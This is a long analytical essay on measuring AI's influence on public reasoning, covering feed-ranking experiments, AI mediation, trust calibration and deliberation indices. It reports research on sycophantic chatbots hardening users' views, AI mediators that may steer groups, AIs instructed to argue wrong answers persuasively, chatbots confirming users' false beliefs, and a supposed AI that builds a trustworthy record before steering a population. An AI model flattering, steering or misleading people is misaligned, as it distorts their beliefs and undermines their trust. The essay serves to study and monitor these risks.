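The team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes a more targeted method. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan hostility, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and, for another, added flagged posts that matched the user's own politics. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

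People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards supporters of the other party than their controls did, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with plausible ranges from almost zero to between four and five points. The changes were about the same for Democrats and Republicans. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

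Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to three or more years of growth in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the national average moves by only about 0.7 points a year. It also doesn't show that a week's change would last, since participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended.

An effect of this size would be hard to find without an experiment. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and an agency surveys 1,000 people each year. The difference between two years then has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If a platform shifted the whole country by two points, the agency couldn't distinguish the change from chance. Larger samples would make the change easier to detect, but the agency still couldn't tell whether the platform or the election campaign caused it.

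The warmer ratings aren't evidence of better deliberation either. Participants had seen fewer hostile posts, but they hadn't talked to anyone on the other side or weighed a new argument. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team removed no posts, to avoid concerns about censorship. Most people would probably welcome less hostility in their feeds, but whoever controls such a ranking can use it to show more hostility or less, and users are unlikely to notice.

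Another worry is that sycophantic chatbots will harden the views people already hold. Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, using three experiments with more than 3,000 people and four political topics. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with the user made views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged the user had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased. The effect on their views came mainly from its one-sided choice of facts, so a chatbot that sounded less flattering but chose facts the same way might harden opinions just as much.

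These experiments support the mechanism that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear, but they don't show how much it affects a country. The conversations were brief, and outside an experiment people also hear from friends, colleagues and television. The effect on a polarization index would also depend on people's starting views. A chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes the two sides of a divided public apart, which raises the variance. If the public already leans one way, the chatbot pushes nearly everyone in the same direction, and the main sign could be a shift in the average. An overseer looking for sycophancy's effects should therefore track how extreme and how certain individuals become, ideally by questioning the same people repeatedly.

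### Agreement through an AI mediator

AI can also bring opinions together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. British participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these rankings to simulate an election and returned the winning statement. Members then criticised the statement in private, and the system revised it.

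Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. These mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms professionals.

To measure division, the researchers subtracted the percentage of a group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous one scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average after mediation. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change, so exposure to other views wasn't enough to raise agreement.

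These results could reflect better deliberation or a mediator that steers people. The agreement score would rise equally whether members had found a position that met everyone's concerns, the machine had talked them into its own view, or the minority had given in. There is some evidence that the minority did not give in. Revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up only 29% of members on average. Still, the majority gained support in about 30% of discussions, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

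A virtual citizens' assembly offered a better test for steering, because 200 people chosen to represent the British population discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. On five of them, opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't move. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, and the fifth was towards encouraging national pride.

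The asylum result also shows that the level at which someone measures division matters a great deal. Groups in the assembly became more united on average across the nine questions. But on asylum, the assembly as a whole went from a minority in favour to an almost even split, which most polarization indices would count as a small rise.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the model's own leanings had caused the shifts. They scored how far each group's statements leaned towards agreeing with the proposal under discussion, and found that this lean did not significantly predict how many members moved that way. The result is reassuring, but the check is fairly weak because the estimated relationship was positive and the data can't rule out a modest effect. The scoring method also tracked participants' own stated positions only moderately well. And a statement might sit in the middle of a group's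 opinions and still influence people through the reasons it includes or leaves out.

The Habermas Machine ran on versions of Chinchilla, a language model that predates ChatGPT, and later systems may be more persuasive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* found relatively little research on whether AI works in deliberation, despite much speculation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation gives people less chance to form them. People who agree on a statement through a machine may like each other no better than before, so a study of mediation should include a thermometer question too.

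Giving similar groups different mediators would be the most informative additional test of whether a mediator is steering them or helping them deliberate. If the groups reach similar conclusions whichever mediator they have, the arguments probably led them there, but if the conclusions change with the mediator, the mediator is steering. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. This suggests that mediation itself brings people together, though it doesn't show whether human and machine mediators would lead them to the same conclusions. Some of the mediators in the test should be human, because models from different companies often give similar answers and could share a bias.

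Researchers can also test a mediator without recruiting anyone. They take the written opinions of a real group, reverse each one while keeping its length and quality as close as possible to the original, and ask the mediator for a new statement. A neutral mediator's statement should reverse too. If a group that is four to one in favour of more immigration gets a firm endorsement, but a group that is four to one against gets a cautious compromise, the mediator leans towards more immigration, which an agreement score would not detect.

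Interviews with participants provide weaker evidence. People who changed their minds for a good reason can often state it and describe the other side's remaining objections, but people also invent reasons afterwards or repeat the AI's. A follow-up survey some months later, without the AI, would show whether people had merely gone along with the group at the time. It wouldn't rule out that the AI had steered them, because the effects of skilled manipulation can also last.

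## How can we tell whether people trust AI and institutions to the right degree?

A group that accepts an AI mediator's statement is trusting the mediator, but an overseer can't tell from a rise in agreement whether the mediator deserved that trust. The same question arises whenever people believe a chatbot, a newspaper or a health ministry. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable only when placed in someone trustworthy, and that misplaced trust is harmful. She finds it puzzling that so many researchers, especially pollsters, study attitudes of trust without asking whether the trust is well placed.

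She distinguishes the level of trust, which is how much people rely on a source, from its calibration, which also depends on how reliable the source is. For example, polls might show that the share of people who trust newspapers fell from 50% to 35% over ten years, but that wouldn't show whether calibration improved. Readers may be better calibrated than before if newspapers became less accurate in that time, but many people may now be ignoring sound reporting if newspapers stayed as accurate.

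### What trust polls leave out

Pollsters have long asked people how much they trust governments and the news media, and they now ask about AI too. They usually report the percentage of people who trust each one. That percentage can't show whether people trust too much or too little, because it contains no information about reliability. Adding a reliability figure isn't enough by itself. If 80% of people trust a chatbot that gives right answers 80% of the time, the match is a coincidence, because one figure is a share of people and the other is a share of answers. The people who trust the chatbot may believe all its wrong answers.

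Another weakness of polls that compare trust in AI with trust in governments and media is that "trust" can mean different things in each case. People who distrust the government may doubt its motives but accept its inflation figures, while people who trust AI may mean only that chatbots usually get facts right. So even if AI scored higher than the press, we couldn't tell from the poll whether people would believe a chatbot or a newspaper when the two disagreed, or which would be right.

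People's behavior can also differ from what they say about trust. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which the nature of a task changed how much people relied on AI without changing how much they said they trusted it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people who mainly used chatbots felt confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

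Pollsters could learn more by asking people how many of 100 specified questions a named chatbot would answer correctly, and then putting those questions to the chatbot. If people guess 95 and the chatbot gets 80 right, they overestimate it by 15. For a newspaper, pollsters could show people some of its stories from last year, including some it later retracted, and record which ones they believe. Readers who believe 70% of the sound stories and 65% of the retracted ones can barely tell them apart, however much they say they trust the paper. However, this test would make a newspaper that never retracts its mistaken stories look perfectly reliable.

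### Following right and wrong advice

The measure used in the newspaper test also works for AI advice. Researchers subtract the rate at which people follow wrong advice from the rate at which they follow right advice. The difference, called discrimination here, is 100 points for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, and zero for someone who follows both equally often.

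Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 right. Its users follow 76 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. That is 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, so they discriminate between the two by only 5 points. Their overall rate of following advice, 94%, might still look like reasonable confidence in a fairly reliable AI. The table compares them with two other groups. Its last column shows what would happen if the AI got only 50 answers right and each group kept following right and wrong advice at its previous rates.

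| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Users' correct answers | Correct answers if the AI gets 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the example | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 78 | About 53 |
| People who follow everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80 | 50 |
| Selective users | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80 | 80 |

The people who follow all of the AI's advice and the selective users start with the same number of correct answers, so an accuracy test wouldn't distinguish them. The difference appears when the AI gets worse, perhaps because of a bad update or tampering. Low discrimination between good and bad advice can therefore leave a society vulnerable for years without visible harm.

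People can get a high score without weighing the AI's advice. Someone who never reads it, and gets 70% of the questions right from their own knowledge, will agree with about 70% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, a difference of 40 points. An overseer therefore needs a comparison group without AI, or a record of what people thought before they saw the advice. If people score 40 without the AI and 5 with it, the advice is displacing knowledge they already had.

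A low score is not always bad either. If an AI is right 99 times in 100 and the user can't check its answers, following all of them is sensible, even though doing so scores zero.

Most experiments use simpler measures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several, including the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice, which is how far someone's estimate moves towards the AI's. A person who guesses 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. These measures show how much people rely on the AI, but they show whether people trust it to the right degree only if researchers report them separately for right and wrong advice.

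A measure that records only whether people follow or reject AI advice misses a third option, which is declining to answer. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who receive AI advice become less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so they did not test the effect of a mostly reliable AI. An overseer should still offer "I don't know" as an answer and count how often people choose it.

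### Experiments on reliance

Giving people more information about an AI's advice can make them follow it more without helping them spot its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with or without written explanations.

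People who saw only the verdict followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, a discrimination of 11.6 points. Those who saw everything followed 77.4% and 64.6%, a discrimination of 12.8 points. Their accuracy was also higher, at 66.9% compared with 61.8%. This gain came almost entirely from following the AI more often, though a designer might see it as a success for the extra information. People in either group would have reached 75% by following the AI every time. Mishra and colleagues connect this result to what other researchers call the blind-adherence paradox, in which encouraging people to follow an AI indiscriminately makes them more accurate when the AI is right more often than they are.

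The extra information had the most influence when the photo and specification assessments agreed. Showing people this agreement raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8% to 80%, but it also raised the share of wrong advice they followed from 62.5% to 75%. Both assessments came from the same model, and Mishra's team had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Citizens who check one chatbot's answer against another's may also trust agreement too much, since different models often give similar answers.

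Expertise gives some protection against incorrect AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors shown an incorrect AI label answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. These rates include mistakes that people would have made anyway, but a control group without AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions, so the AI caused some of the errors.

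People may also learn over time which AI deserves their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then received AI advice on five of them. About half the students discussed each question with the AI, and the rest saw a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the AI always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence.

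Among students who had conversations and learned the correct answers, the previously reliable AI talked 67% out of their correct answer on the fifth question, and the unreliable AI talked 21% out of theirs. Among students who never learned the answers, the reliable AI changed the minds of 38% and the unreliable AI 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without feedback, giving four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the AI's influence.

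The 67% also shows how calibrated trust can go wrong. These students had good reason to trust an AI that had been right four times out of four, but it then misled them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes rational trust from trust successfully placed in a trustworthy person, and the students' trust was only the first kind. An AI system could build up the same kind of record before trying to steer a population.

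In the first four conversations, students who received no feedback accepted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 48% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. But rejecting some of its wrong answers didn't make them more wary of it on the fifth question. In the first experiment, students who did receive feedback noticed that an unreliable AI was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. User complaints may therefore alert an overseer to an unreliable AI without revealing whether it is manipulating people.

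The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone received feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with humans 65% of the time. On the final question, they accepted 78% of the AI's true claims and 63% of its false ones, a difference of 15 points. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%, a difference of 32 points. This suggests that people are worse at telling true claims from false ones when an AI advises them, though the gap between 15 and 32 points could be due to chance.

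All these results come from factual puzzles and conversations of a few minutes, with an AI instructed to persuade. People may be harder to persuade about politics, where they have stronger commitments and more sources to compare.

### Signs of misplaced trust in real conversations

Laboratory experiments can't show how often people misplace their trust in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of misplaced trust in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper describes a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly rated each conversation's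 potential to disempower the user.

| Category | What the researchers looked for | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms false beliefs or gives fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
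| Action distortion | The user hands personal decisions or messages to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Signs that the harm had happened included a user acting on a false belief, or sending a message the AI had written and regretting it. The AI rarely fabricated things outright. Far more often, the user looked for confirmation of a belief, the AI gave it, and the user built further beliefs on it.

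A severe rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. Rates also varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. For monitoring public reasoning, the society and culture figure is more useful than the overall average.

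The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Disempowerment was generally more common in conversations where these conditions were more severe.

Users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This was true even when the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values or made judgments that weren't really theirs. An overseer therefore can't treat user satisfaction as evidence that people's trust is well placed.

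In the rated sample, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharpest increase, but users may also have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have begun leaving ratings.

The rates are rough estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, a standard that counts a "moderate" rating as agreement with a human's "severe". An earlier screening step missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect regret that a user never mentioned to the AI. Another company's chatbot might also produce quite different rates.

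The study also measures only one side of trust calibration, because it doesn't count cases in which people rejected good advice. *The Decision to Verify* warns that such under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything personal would do very well on Sharma's measures, but its users would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

### Beliefs that outlast the conversation

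Most users in Sharma's study who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* sets out three conditions for belief offloading. The AI's output must be a real cause of the belief, the person must reason or act on the belief, and the belief must continue to guide them over time and in other situations. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

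Someone who asks an AI whether a tax is fair, adopts its answer and votes accordingly has let it form a commitment that other citizens can reasonably ask them to justify. This goes further than saving a phone number on a device, which only hands over the work of remembering it. The voter may still feel that the opinion is entirely their own. Because most users rely on the same few chatbots, an update to one of them could also shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

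*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes ordinary offloading from what the researchers Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Offloading can support a person's own judgment, whereas cognitive surrender means accepting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override that judgment.

Measures of advice-taking can't detect belief offloading once it is complete, because the person may never ask the AI about the subject again. *Belief Offloading* is a conceptual paper and doesn't estimate how common the process is. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss an issue with an AI or to study it without one, then question both groups six months later. The questions should also cover related issues and people's reasons for their views.

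### When nobody has the answer key

To score trust this way, someone has to know which advice was right. O'Neill points out that people don't need trust where they have guarantees or proofs. Calibration is therefore easiest to measure in situations where people have the least need for trust.

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why useful feedback is rare outside the laboratory. People usually ask AI about things they don't already know. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and by then many other things will have affected them. Some historical, personal and political questions never get a decisive answer. A government that follows an AI's advice on schooling faces all these difficulties.

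Experts can often provide the missing answers, but this method fails once the AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose the AI gets 95 of 100 two-option questions right, a panel of experts gets 80, and they are never both wrong on the same question. The two disagree on 25 questions, and the AI is right on 20 of them. If researchers use the panel's answers as the key, a user who always follows the AI will seem to over-rely on it 25 times, although the AI is wrong on only five of those questions. A user who always sides with the panel will score a perfect 100 points for discrimination but get 15 fewer questions right than the user who follows the AI.

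In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI systems by whether they are demonstrably competent, whether their claims are open to refutation, and whether they show intellectual virtues. People could use these standards to assess an AI's trustworthiness without checking every answer, but someone would still have to judge whether the AI meets them. Marchal and colleagues warn that human review of AI systems' work could become obsolete as the systems take over more knowledge production.

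Overseers can still test people's trust by planting errors. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it influenced people's finished work. An agency could run the same test with officials who agree to take part. The test would show whether officials catch errors the agency can write, but it couldn't include mistakes that only the AI would recognise.

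Forecasts also provide a partial check, because events eventually show who was right. But here too, the questions an overseer can score differ from those on which a government most needs advice. Suppose an AI makes 200 accurate traffic forecasts and then recommends a change to the constitution. Ministers would have good reason to trust it about traffic, but on the constitution they would be in much the same position as Jones's students at the fifth question, except that nobody could tell them the answer afterwards.

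## How is the quality of public argument measured?

Ministers who can't check an AI's advice on the constitution can still explain the reasons for it and respond to objections. Researchers can score how well they do this, and there are established methods for scoring the reasoning in a single speech, in a group of people who have discussed an issue, and in a whole country.

### Scoring a speech

The best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) derives it from Jürgen Habermas's account of good discussion. Coders read a transcript speech by speech and score only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't be decided.

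Suppose a councillor says: "We should keep the village school open. If it closes, village families will have to put their children on a bus for two hours a day, and the children will arrive too tired to learn. Councillor Hall says the clinic needs the money, and she's right to worry about that. So let's shut the top floor and keep only the infant classes." A coder might score the speech like this.

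| Category | Possible scores | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | 1 | Nobody stops the councillor from speaking |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 2 | One complete argument links closure to a harm; a 3 requires two |
| Content of justification | 0–2 | 0 | It appeals to village families and doesn't mention the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | 1 | It neither praises nor criticises the families |
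| Respect for others' demands | 0–2 | 1 | It opposes the closure without insults or praise |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 3 | It accepts that the clinic's needs matter |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | 2 | It offers a compromise on the issue under debate |

Another coder might disagree with the third score, because help for the least advantaged counts as an appeal to the common good, and some people would count tired small children among the least advantaged.

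Steenbergen and a colleague tested how often such disagreements arise by separately coding 56 speeches from a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. But 168 of those judgments concerned features that didn't vary in this debate, such as whether speakers could take part normally. Excluding these, they agreed on 87% of judgments, and on the level of justification they agreed 73% of the time. That is still respectable, but both coders had helped design the index, so an agency's newly trained staff might agree less often.

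Combining the scores into one number is harder. In the Commons debate, respect for others' demands tended to fall when the other scores rose, at least in the nine speeches where the researchers could compare them. They left that score out, along with the features that didn't vary. Their simplest index added the level of justification, respect for groups, and one point for any appeal to the common good. The village councillor would get 3 out of 6, below the debate's average of about 4, and would get no points for conceding to an opponent or offering a compromise.

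The Discourse Quality Index also doesn't check facts. If the bus journey really takes ten minutes, the speech still gets a 2 for justification. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) list the substance of arguments and the sincerity of speakers among the things the index doesn't measure. Habermas's theory requires speakers to mean what they say, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out because coders can't observe a speaker's true preferences.

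Another weakness is that coders score each speech separately. In *Improving the Operationalization and Measurement of Deliberative Quality by Analyzing Interactions*, Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues point out that theorists treat quality as a property of a whole exchange. Ten well-argued speeches could all score highly even if no speaker had learned anything from the others.

### Comparing reasons with preferences

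In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) use a survey instead of a transcript to test whether people's reasons are connected to the policies they prefer. For their Deliberative Reason Index, each member of a group sorts roughly 20 to 40 statements about an issue, covering both facts and values, from "most agree" to "most disagree". These statements are called considerations. Each person then ranks a handful of policy options. In an Australian citizens' jury on a track through the Daintree rainforest, one consideration was that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, and the options ranged from paving the track to closing it.

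The researchers then compare people two at a time. For each pair they calculate the correlation between the two people's considerations, x, and the correlation between their rankings of the options, y. Both run from −1, for opposite answers, to 1, for identical ones. If a group shares an understanding of the issue, two people who agree on the considerations should also want similar things, and two who disagree should differ about as much over the options. So x and y should be close. The distance from a perfect match is

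d = |x − y| / √2.

The researchers average each person's distances over all the pairs that include them, then combine these averages into a group score. They scale the score so that higher values mean greater consistency and random answers score about zero.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cal disagree about closing a street to cars. Ben shares most of Ana's concerns about safety and noise, but he ranks the options much as Cal does because he and Cal support the same party. During the discussion, Ben notices that his ranking doesn't fit his concerns and changes it, while everyone's concerns stay the same.

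| Pair | Considerations (x) | Options before (y) | Distance before | Options after (y) | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.27 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ana and Cal | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.14 | −0.8 | 0.14 |
| Ben and Cal | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.6 | 0.14 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | | 0.09 |

Consistency improves a great deal, although Ana and Cal disagree as strongly as before. Disagreement therefore doesn't count as failure on the index, which is an advantage over most polarization measures.

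But Ben could also have removed the mismatch less admirably, by keeping his ranking and adopting Cal's view of the considerations. That would have made x −0.8 with Ana and 0.8 with Cal, and the average distance would still have fallen to 0.09. The index alone can't show whether people acted on their reasons or found reasons for what they already wanted. The survey records both sets of answers, so an overseer should check which set changed.

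Niemeyer and colleagues found that scores rose in 16 of 19 forums. Across all the forums, taking part raised scores by about 0.11 on a scale where most groups fall between 0 and 1. The Daintree jury had 12 members, and therefore 66 pairs. Its score rose from −0.07 to 0.49, an unusually large gain. In a Swedish study, scores rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys.

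Forums did best when members first got to know one another and agreed on rules for their discussion, especially on complex issues. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones. When the issue was complex, promising members direct influence on policy seemed to make their reasoning worse, perhaps because they began to argue strategically. These findings come from Western countries, and the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 participants. If participants who found the discussion frustrating were less likely to complete the surveys, the gains look larger than they were.

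A score can also rise because dissenters leave. At one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics walked out after realising they wouldn't prevail, and the group's score improved. An agency that tracked only the score would record this as better reasoning. Agencies should also report how many people dropped out and what views they held.

The index's most serious weakness for judging AI influence is that it counts unanimity as consistency. If an assistant persuaded everyone to accept the same considerations and rank the options identically, x and y would both be 1 for every pair, and the group would look perfectly consistent. Niemeyer and colleagues recognise that such conformity would raise the score, but reply that members answered in private and that pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent. They also think it unlikely that members just absorbed an expert's view of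 the issue, because forums present several competing perspectives. This safeguard is much weaker if most of the public asks the same assistant. An overseer should therefore calculate the score separately for pairs who still disagree, and publish it alongside the effective number of views.

*deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) provides free software for the calculation, with data from 24 forums. The software includes a test that can help an overseer judge whether a small group's score might be due to chance. The test repeatedly shuffles the links between considerations and preferences and counts how often a shuffled group scores at least as high as the real one.

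### Rating a whole country

At the national level, the main source is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate countries. Its deliberative component combines their answers to five questions:

- How far do political leaders give public, reasoned justifications for important policy changes?
- How far do they justify those changes by the common good?
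- How far do they acknowledge and respect counterarguments?
- How wide a range of people do they consult?
- How wide and how independent is public discussion of major policies?

The first three closely resemble categories in the Discourse Quality Index, but an expert answers each with a single judgment about a whole country over a year. Four of the five concern leaders, so most of the component wouldn't change if AI made citizens worse at defending their opinions while ministers kept giving well-argued speeches.

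Our World in Data's *Deliberative political institutions index (central estimate)* (2026) covers 1900 to 2025, a much longer period than the other measures. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports far-reaching declines in almost every aspect of democracy over the past decade. Freedom of expression was deteriorating in 44 countries in 2025, up from seven in 2005. The report's main index measures elections, civil liberties and checks on government power, which together make up liberal democracy, rather than the quality of argument. Its average across countries has fallen by 10% since a peak in 2012.

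Much of this decline has an obvious cause other than AI. Governments in 32 of the 44 countries that V-Dem classifies as becoming more autocratic have censored the media. A fall in the deliberative component in one of these countries would be weak evidence that chatbots had caused it.

V-Dem's scores are also hard to use as an alarm. The decline in liberal democracy since 2012 became statistically significant only in 2020, and a change in one country's public debate could take just as long to confirm. V-Dem recalculates all its scores every year, including those for past years. An agency that set an alarm level using one edition would have to recalculate it for each new one, or a data revision could trigger the alarm even if public debate hadn't changed. Researchers also dispute whether the experts' own pessimism affects their ratings.

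### Between the forum and the country

The most informative measures of public argument describe small, carefully organised groups, while measures that cover everyone are crude. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. These assemblies have facilitators and balanced information, which most political arguments lack. A country could therefore run excellent assemblies every year while reasoning outside them got steadily worse.

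An agency could help close this gap by putting the same questions to 1,000 randomly chosen citizens who haven't attended a forum each year. Niemeyer and colleagues already calculate scores before deliberation begins, and they interpret a low starting score as a sign of poor reasoning in the wider public. Comparing all 499,500 pairs of respondents would be easy for a computer. However, scores are strictly comparable only when the questionnaire stays the same, and political issues change. For example, a list of considerations about road tolls written in 2026 may omit the main argument about them in 2031.

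Another way is to score the arguments that people already have in public. *A Discourse Analysis Framework* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied automated measures of deliberation to congressional committee hearings from 2005 to 2023 and selected Reddit communities from 2008 to 2023. Nearly all of this text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so an overseer can use such records to build a baseline from before most people had an AI to write for them, which a new survey can't provide. But neither source is a representative sample of the public, and many political conversations, including those with chatbots, leave no public record.

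### How well does software code arguments?

Human coders can't read millions of speeches and comments, so monitoring at this scale depends on software. *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2025) tested whether language models from OpenAI and Google could apply the Discourse Quality Index to parliamentary debates. With enough coded examples in their instructions, the models were about as reliable as human coders. Reliability improved most with the first few examples and levelled off at 25 to 50, though performance on some categories still needed to improve.

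*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared a model with eight people who rated contributions to online video discussions. The model came closer to the other raters' average than individual raters did. But pairs of people did better than the model at rating justification, and groups of three did better on all four qualities in the study. An agency could reasonably let a model rate every contribution and have three people check a sample.

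Automated measures are much less accurate for some qualities than for others. In *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality*, Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2025) compared more than 50 automated measures with human coding of 3,862 comments on news videos. They looked at incivility, interaction between users, political diversity and rationality, and judged rationality mainly by whether a comment contained reasoning and background information. Newer methods generally performed better than older ones, but how much better depended heavily on the quality being measured.

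Rationality was the hardest to code, even for people. *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, the study's supplement, reports that agreement between the human coders was 0.67 for incivility but only 0.23 for rationality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false positives, three large models scored between 0.24 and 0.46 at identifying rational comments in the training data, compared with about 0.65 for liberal or conservative ones.

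All three models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at recognising an argument. But even a perfect model's results for rationality would be hard to interpret, because the human coders whose labels were treated as correct often disagreed with one another. Bosley's results were probably better partly because parliamentary speeches are longer and more formal than comments under a video, and partly because the Discourse Quality Index gives detailed rules. An overseer shouldn't assume a model that codes parliamentary speeches well will also do well on social media.

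Software is best at measuring qualities that matter less to public reasoning, such as how often people insult each other. An overseer would welcome fewer insults but mainly wants to know whether people still give and understand reasons.

Even when coders and models agree on a score, their agreement doesn't show that a high score means good deliberation. The review *Textual Indicators of Deliberative Dialogue* found 123 indicators in 67 studies and concluded that their criterion validity was low. Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an independent standard, such as whether participants later understand the issue better.

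### When an AI wrote the text

AI drafting can inflate these scores, just as it can make public comments on regulations look more thoughtful. Suppose the village councillor asks a chatbot to improve the speech about the school. The chatbot adds a second complete reason, that guarding an empty building would be expensive, a line about the good of the whole county, and some praise for the families. The speech's score on the simplest index rises from 3 to the maximum of 6. The councillor still wants the same thing and may not be able to defend the new reason.

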